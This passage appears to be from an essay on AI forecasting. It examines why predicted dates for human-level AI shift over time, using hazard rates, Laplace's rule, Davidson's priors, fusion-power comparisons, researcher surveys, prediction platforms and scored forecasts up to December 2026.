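Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish steady work, or "grind", from insight. People can predict steady work fairly well. Managers make good estimates for projects they aren't directly involved in, and even video games, which take a lot of creative work, rarely miss their release dates by a huge margin. Insights are much harder to date. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala thought that how long the Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved suggested a proof was probably not close, and that any predicted date would need a very wide margin of error. They considered AI even harder to predict, because nobody could list the insights it lacked, while Riemann had at least written down what needed proving. Forecasts based on computing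 power, like Hans Moravec's, treat AI as steady work, which they accept only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed.

The hypothesis was proved 14 years later, using AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the predicted date on the forecasting website Metaculus was in the 2040s in July 2026 and about 2035 just before the announcement in November. Some users rarely update their answers, so the true expectation was probably a little earlier. Thirty-five days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050". The Metaculus date had moved closer but was still about nine years too late. Unknown insights make forecasts unreliable, and predicted dates can be too late as well as too early.

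### Changing definitions

Another complaint is that people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, so the standard for human-level AI keeps rising. Chess is the usual example, since few people still saw it as the core of human thought after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

Recent mathematics has produced similar reactions. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an almost ninety-year-old algebra problem. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg called this "exactly the kind of thing I would expect AI to be able to do", according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. He thought it revealed little about AI's abilities, since machines can check far more polynomials than people can. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Tao thought brute force would have been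 highly unlikely to find the counterexample. After the Riemann proof, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raised the possibility that the intelligence the proof required doesn't extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

Such reactions can be fair. Deep Blue could only play chess, so researchers had learned that chess requires less general ability than they had thought. A person's earlier statements can help distinguish a fair revision from an excuse. For example, a mathematician who predicted in 2025 that AI would soon find counterexamples of this kind has good reason to be unimpressed.

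Changing definitions can explain why people disagree about whether a vague forecast has come true. They explain much less about forecasts of a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work, because that standard was already demanding when Simon described it in the 1950s, and no machine has met it since.

### The same chance every year

A forecaster can also keep moving the date for good mathematical reasons. Suppose human-level AI depends on a discovery that is equally likely to come in any year. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the coming year, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the probability of still having no success after *t* years is

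S(t) = e^(−λt)

The median wait is the time it takes for this probability to fall to one half:

t = ln 2 ÷ λ ≈ 0.693 ÷ λ

With λ at about 3.5% a year, the median wait is 20 years. The formula doesn't include the time that has already passed, so the right answer is 20 years in 1956, 1986 and 2026. Radioactive atoms behave the same way. An atom of promethium-145 has an even chance of decaying within about 18 years, no matter how old it is.

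Mathematical conjectures seem to have behaved like this too. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a study of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with data up to 2020. The share that remained unsolved halved about every 117 years, so an open conjecture had roughly a 0.6% chance of being solved each year. One that had been open for two centuries was about as likely to be solved in the next decade as a new one. The list is skewed, since people may remember an old conjecture better if someone solved it, and very hard problems are more likely to become famous.

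The rate of 0.6% a year also didn't last. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one in a hundred conjectures to be settled in any six months. About a third of the most-discussed open problems were settled in the second half of 2026, during the wave of AI results.

The length of the search for AI counts against a constant 20-year wait. If the search began with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, three 20-year periods had passed by 2016. With a 1/2 chance of success in each period, the chance that all three would pass without success was (1/2)³, or 12.5%.

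| Hazard rate | Median wait | Chance of no success by 2016 | Chance of no success by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 10 years | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| 1.4% | 50 years | 44% | 38% |
| 0.7% | 100 years | 66% | 62% |

A chance of 12.5%, or even 8.8%, isn't low enough to rule out the 20-year wait, but the failures are still evidence against it. Someone who thought in 1956 that a 20-year and a 100-year wait were equally likely, and who knew only that the machine had not arrived by 2026, should now favour the longer one by seven to one. A forecaster who knew the hazard rate would be right to keep the horizon constant, but nobody knows it, so failure should normally lengthen the forecast.

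### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much to learn from a run of identical results. His example was the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that before the first trial every possible success rate, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is then 1/(n + 2). The probability that the next *k* tries all fail is

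(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

This equals one half when k = n + 1. If each year counts as one try, the median wait is therefore one year longer than the time already spent.

| Year of forecast | Date with a constant 3.5% chance | Wait under Laplace's rule | Date under Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1976 | 1 year | 1957 |
| 1966 | 1986 | 11 years | 1977 |
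| 1986 | 2006 | 31 years | 2017 |
| 2006 | 2026 | 51 years | 2057 |
| 2026 | 2046 | 71 years | 2097 |

Under Laplace's rule, the predicted date moves two years later every year, as Good's date did in the 1960s. A forecaster who knew only the number of failed years would therefore have been too optimistic if they had kept saying "twenty years" after about 1975.

### Davidson's starting point

Laplace's rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, rejects the rule for AI because such high early chances are absurd when everyone knows that very ambitious projects rarely succeed at once. The early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each try lasts. If each lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

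Davidson estimated when computer programs would be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, and for no more money. He kept Laplace's method of learning from failure but replaced the 50% starting chance with a much lower one. If the chance in the first year is 1/N, then under his preferred settings, after *n* failed years, the chance in the next year is 1/(N + n) and the median wait is N + n − 1 years. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Good's forecasts of 16 years in 1962 and 24 years in 1970 happen to fit the median formula exactly if N is 11 and the count starts in 1956, though he gave no sign of reasoning this way.

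To choose N, Davidson looked at how long comparable achievements had taken. He found 11 cases in which a scientific field had reached an ambitious goal, with a median time of 75 years. Since a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, he took 1/300 as a cautious estimate from this group. He got about 1/170 from the conjectures and less than 1/130 from the rarity of inventions that transform work and society. He called all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on about 1/300, but considered anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable.

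Because the starting chance is so low, decades of failure reduce it only slightly, from 1/300 a year in 1956 to 1/364 in 2020. A person who always expected the work to take centuries learns little from its first 64 years. On Davidson's account, the long record of failure is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't near, and people who cite it must get most of their doubt from how hard they thought the problem was to begin with.

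Davidson also questioned whether a year should count as one try. There were far more researchers in 2020 than in 1960, and they had far bigger computers, so a year of their work might deserve to count as many tries. He made versions in which a try is a 1% increase in the total research done so far, or in the computing used for the largest AI system.

| Method | Chance of human-level AI by 2036, if none by 2020 |
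|---|---|
| Constant 3.5% a year | 43% |
| Laplace's rule, counting years from 1956 | 20% |
| Davidson, counting years | 4% |
| Davidson, counting research | 8% |
| Davidson, counting computing | 15% |
| Davidson, all versions combined | 8% |

The combined figure includes some chance that human-level AI is impossible. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible give figures from 1% to 18%. His combined estimate for 2100 is 20%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives a 10% chance by about 2044 and a median after 2100.

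Davidson meant these figures as a starting point, to be adjusted for other evidence. They deliberately leave out how close existing machines are to the goal. In 2021 he thought this evidence should lower the chance for the next few years, because the best systems were nowhere near the goal. As of December 2026, after the year's results in mathematics, the same kind of evidence raises the chance.

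This adjustment is another reason a careful forecaster might keep predicting the same number of years. Every year without success should lengthen the predicted wait, and visible progress should shorten it. If the two effects cancel out, the forecast will still be "twenty years". We could identify such forecasters by their reasons, but many of the old forecasts didn't include any.

### Fusion power

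Fusion power, which would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei as the Sun does, has the same reputation as AI. An old joke says that it is always thirty years away. But Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls from sixty years in the field that the predicted wait grew. When the research programmes were ten years old, the reactor was ten years away. After twenty years it was twenty years away, and after thirty it was thirty. The predicted wait equalled the time already spent, which is almost exactly what Laplace's rule gives.

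Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, used 45 texts from 1985 to 2022. They fitted a curve to the predicted number of years until a first demonstration plant. Adding that number to the year of the forecast gives the predicted date.

| Year | Predicted wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| About 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| About 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| About 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
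| About 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

The predicted date for fusion moved back by about 19 years in the first decade, about ten in the second and not at all in the third. The forecasts roughly followed Laplace's rule at first, then stayed the same number of years away, then kept to a fixed date, so no single habit or motive fits all three decades.

Takeda and his colleagues conclude that the joke is wrong, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. When they fitted straight lines instead, the wait shrank by 0.25 years per year for demonstration plants and 0.43 for commercial ones. (One sentence of their text swaps the two figures.) The wait would shrink by 1 year per year if the predicted date stayed fixed, and by 0 if fusion always stayed the same number of years away. Chance could explain the difference between either result and 0. They also counted at least a dozen repetitions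 of the joke as forecasts. For example, they recorded a fifty-year forecast from a book that set out to dispel the idea that fusion is always fifty years away. Most of these entries concern commercial plants, so the figures for demonstration plants are more trustworthy.

The recent drop may also be partly due to who is making the forecasts. Three out of four private fusion companies expect to generate power during the 2030s, and a company that told investors to wait fifty years would not raise much money. Takeda is also chief strategist of a fusion start-up, according to Gizmodo.

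## AI forecasts since 2016 and how they have fared

The old forecasts of AI came from different people answering different questions, so it is hard to tell whether anyone's predicted wait stayed the same. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly identical questions four times since 2016, so we can see whether the predicted wait has changed between surveys. Enough time has also passed to check some of the smaller steps the researchers predicted on the way to human-level AI.

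### The horizon in four surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round of the survey. The researchers wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a higher standard than human-level AI because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. A smaller group gave a date by which machines could do every *job* better and more cheaply.

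Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, and they report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The fourth round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. The sample sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the latest dates come from Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

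| Survey | Respondents | Every task: date | Horizon | Every job: date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 | 122 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years |

In 2016, researchers expected AI to be able to do every task by 2061, 45 years away. In 2024, they expected it by 2042, 18 years away, so the horizon fell by 27 years in eight. It would have fallen by only eight years if they had kept to 2061, and a constant 45-year horizon would have moved the date to 2069.

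Nearly all of the change in the forecast date came after 2022. The date moved by only one year in the first six years, as if the researchers had a fixed date in mind. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the second and third rounds. The group had said 45 years in 2016, but someone who saw only the last two rounds would see another forecast of "about twenty years".

Only 10% of those invited to the fourth round replied, and their answers predate the advances of 2025 and 2026. According to Portfolio, the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

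### Every task and every job

Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job. Yet in the 2016 forecasts, the date for jobs was 77 years later than the date for tasks, and in the 2024 forecasts it was still 56 years later.

Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest several reasons. Before giving a date for all jobs, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automating all of them seem harder. Some respondents may have considered physical work only when the question was about jobs. Others may have estimated when employers would use the machines, although the question asked only when machines could do the work.

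*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey at three AI conferences. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do 90% of paid human tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50. The median forecast thus allowed as much time for going from 90% to 99% as for reaching 90%, which supports the idea that the hardest cases matter most.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. In 2023 half of the respondents named the year for a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. The first group's answers put machines that could do every task 17 years away, and the second group's put them 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting and averaging the curves also require judgement. In 2016, for example, the averaged curves gave 2061, while the median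 individual answer was 2057.

The headline date is therefore much less precise than a single year suggests. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) acknowledges that leaving out the answers about jobs biases this date. The fall since 2022 in the predicted time to human-level AI is more reliable, because it appears in the answers to both questions.

### Was the 2016 panel accurate or lucky?

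The researchers also gave dates for 32 narrower achievements, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. The writer Scott Alexander graded these forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2023. He found that the 2016 panel had been too early on six milestones and too late on six others, as one would hope from median dates. Only one result fell outside the panel's 90% range. The researchers had been almost sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not.

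The 2022 panel answered the same questions and did far worse. Nine of the milestones had happened by the time Alexander wrote, all earlier than the panel expected. Some had happened before the survey. The program Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the panel expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey closed, and the panel had expected those to take between four and ten years.

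Alexander suspects that the first panel was lucky. In his view, people choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, and they choose much the same number whenever they are asked, so the same answers can look good if given in 2016 and bad if given in 2022. But the panels did not simply repeat themselves. The typical milestone's date moved three years later between the surveys, when it would have moved six if the panels had given the same number of years and not at all if they had kept to the same date.

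Many of the median dates in Alexander's tables also look rounded. Fifteen of the 32 from 2016 were exactly ten years ahead, and 16 of those from 2022 were exactly five years ahead. It seems unlikely that half of such a varied list would arrive in the same year.

One of the panel's most impressive successes depends on which summary one uses. According to Alexander, the panel predicted that AI would write good high-school history essays in 2023, the year he judged that it could. The 2016 paper gives 2026 for the same milestone. The difference probably comes from how each source combined the panel's answers.

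His grading in 2023 also came too soon to catch the panel's largest errors, because few people then would have guessed how early a milestone predicted for the 2050s might arrive. The 2016 panel expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition in 2051 and to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066. In 2025 DeepSeek's mathematical model scored 118 out of 120 on a recent Putnam paper, and by 2026 AI was settling important open problems. The panel's dates were about 26 and 40 years too late. The 2022 panel's dates, 2027 and 2037, were much closer.

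The first panel's forecasts were, on the whole, more lucky than accurate. The panel knew roughly which problems were easier, but its good score in 2023 depended a lot on when Alexander graded it.

### Forecasting platforms and expert panels

Metaculus is a website that scores its users' predictions and gives more weight to users with good records, so one might expect it to do better than AI experts, who are not necessarily experts in forecasting. One popular question is when a single AI system will pass a university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, pass a Turing test and explain its choices. Alexander reports that the predicted date began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose gradually by about 15 years for no obvious reason. It dropped sharply in April 2022, when Google showed that language models were still improving as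 expected with size, and hardly changed after the release of ChatGPT.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried to avoid such swings with a more elaborate version of Moravec's calculation that included the cost of training a system and how much companies would spend on it. Her median estimate was 2052 in 2020 and 2040 two years later. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judges that the forecast's main assumptions held up well but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Sarma and colleagues found that by early 2026, forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power were centred on the 2030s.

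The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, gives later dates. Its panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers questions the panel answered in April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost.

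The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. But these dates assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The chance by 2050 is then about

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The experts' overall probability reaches 50% when their conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. Their conditional probability is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it reaches 62.5% about halfway between those dates, which puts the unconditional median at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the median answers to two questions, but quoting 2050 alone overstates the panel's confidence.

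The institute has changed this kind of wording before, after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). It had reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The 23% was actually the experts' average forecast of the share of panellists who would choose the rapid-progress description in 2030.

### Todd's scoring

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of forecasts with the results. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader could have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

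| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% correct (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of software task completed 80% of the time | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

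The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and uses a measure by METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take on a range of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 1.5 hours when the panel began answering in April 2026 and had doubled before the questionnaire closed.

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath, but his forecast was still 62 percentage points too low with three months left in the forecast period. He gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and forecasters did not know whether the faster pace would last, so they tended to guess a pace between the old and the new. Todd also assumed that scores would rise in a straight line. When a test is new, going from 2% to 4% can take as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a few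 improvements of the same size can turn a low score into a high one.

AI progressed in mathematics faster than almost everyone expected. In 2023 the surveyed researchers expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2050. A year later they said 2054. The 2023 respondents also named jobs likely to be among the last that machines could take over, and they chose computing and mathematics most often. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven prize problems, in November 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported. Todd thinks AI had probably already solved another, about the equations of fluid flow, in September.

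"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI soon. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on three of the other four tests of ability. They underestimated revenue by almost half, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion, but overestimated public worry about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

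Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 scored no better than those who expected a longer wait, so one year of accurate forecasts is a risky basis for trusting someone's long-range dates. Two forecasters can agree on next year's AI test scores but disagree completely about how much those scores matter for ordinary work. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

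In the boldest detailed forecast, the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's final stage would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes their group's November update, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

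### Short deadlines that passed

Todd's favorable verdict on company leaders does not fit some of their best-known promises. In August 2016 Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, announced that the company would have cars without steering wheels or pedals carrying paying passengers by 2021. Ford gave up on the project in 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that more than a million of its cars would be working as driverless taxis in 2020. Tesla's service began in June 2025 with a small number of cars in Austin, Texas, each with an employee on board. Driverless taxis already existed in Phoenix in 2020, so both men were right that engineers could build them, but they badly underestimated how long it would take to make them work in many places.

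AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five and marked four of them as missed. The one that succeeded was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses look rather different from one another when checked against what the speakers said.

| Statement | Deadline | Verdict |
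|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, at a Toronto conference, 2016: deep learning will do better than radiologists in five years, or perhaps ten | 2021 or 2026 | Missed for the job as a whole |
| Elon Musk, on X, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 | Missed on any broad reading of "smarter" |
| Sam Altman, in his blog post *Reflections*, January 2025: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" this year | End of 2025 | Too vague to score |
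| Dario Amodei, at the Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for code in general |

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Programs can now match specialists at reading some kinds of scan, but radiologists do much other work, and hospitals still employ and train them. Altman, who runs OpenAI, said only that agents "may" arrive, and companies were using some by the end of 2025, so the verdict in the ledger seems harsh. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was wrong about the date but closer on the direction, since AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies by late 2026.

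Amodei's forecast fits Todd's rule of six to 18 months fairly well, at least within those companies. The forecasts about cars miss it by years. Software companies can release an improved program to everyone at once, whereas a driverless car must handle rare and dangerous situations and needs permission to operate in each new place. The ledger's success rate of one in five is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because the ledger is a deliberate selection of the most publicized ones.

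### Dates given in 2026

Some prominent forecasters have changed their minds recently. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He had once observed that models were becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predicted, but more useful only at the slower rate sceptics predicted. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

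The researcher Ege Erdil has long predicted slower AI progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), he gave 2040 as his median forecast for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

| Forecaster | What they expect | Median or expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
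| Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge jobs | 2034 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals at desk work | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| Researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every job | 2098 |

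The definitions explain only part of this spread. Erdil's full automation is a much harder goal than the desk work in the experts' question, yet he expects it ten years sooner. Alexander's uncertainty is almost as wide as the differences between forecasters. He gives a 25% chance by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045 in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He also expects a delay between AI being able to do most knowledge jobs and actually doing half of them, and gives an even chance that the delay will be shorter than ten years.

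### What AI can and cannot do in December 2026

The strongest models answer expert questions in most academic subjects, prove new theorems, and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September an AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

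AI has improved more gradually at ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's attempts at thousands of realistic text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 models will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88 to 97% of the time.

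AI is weaker at open-ended research and physical work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the best language model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at simple tasks with a simulated robot.

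Whether this amounts to human-level AI depends on the definition, and the older ones vary a great deal.

| Standard | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Passing for a person in a short typed conversation (Turing, 1950) | Met |
| Any work that a man can do (Simon, 1960) | Not met |
| About 80% of human jobs (Nilsson, 2011–12) | Not met |
| Most human professions, as well as a typical person (Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13) | Not met, because many professions are physical |
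| Every task, better and more cheaply than people (Grace and colleagues, 2016) | Not met |

Turing's is the only one of these that machines have clearly met, and it falls well short of human-level AI. Researchers disagree about whether machines have met a looser standard. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought such a system already existed, and another 24% expected one within two years. Yet 52% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.
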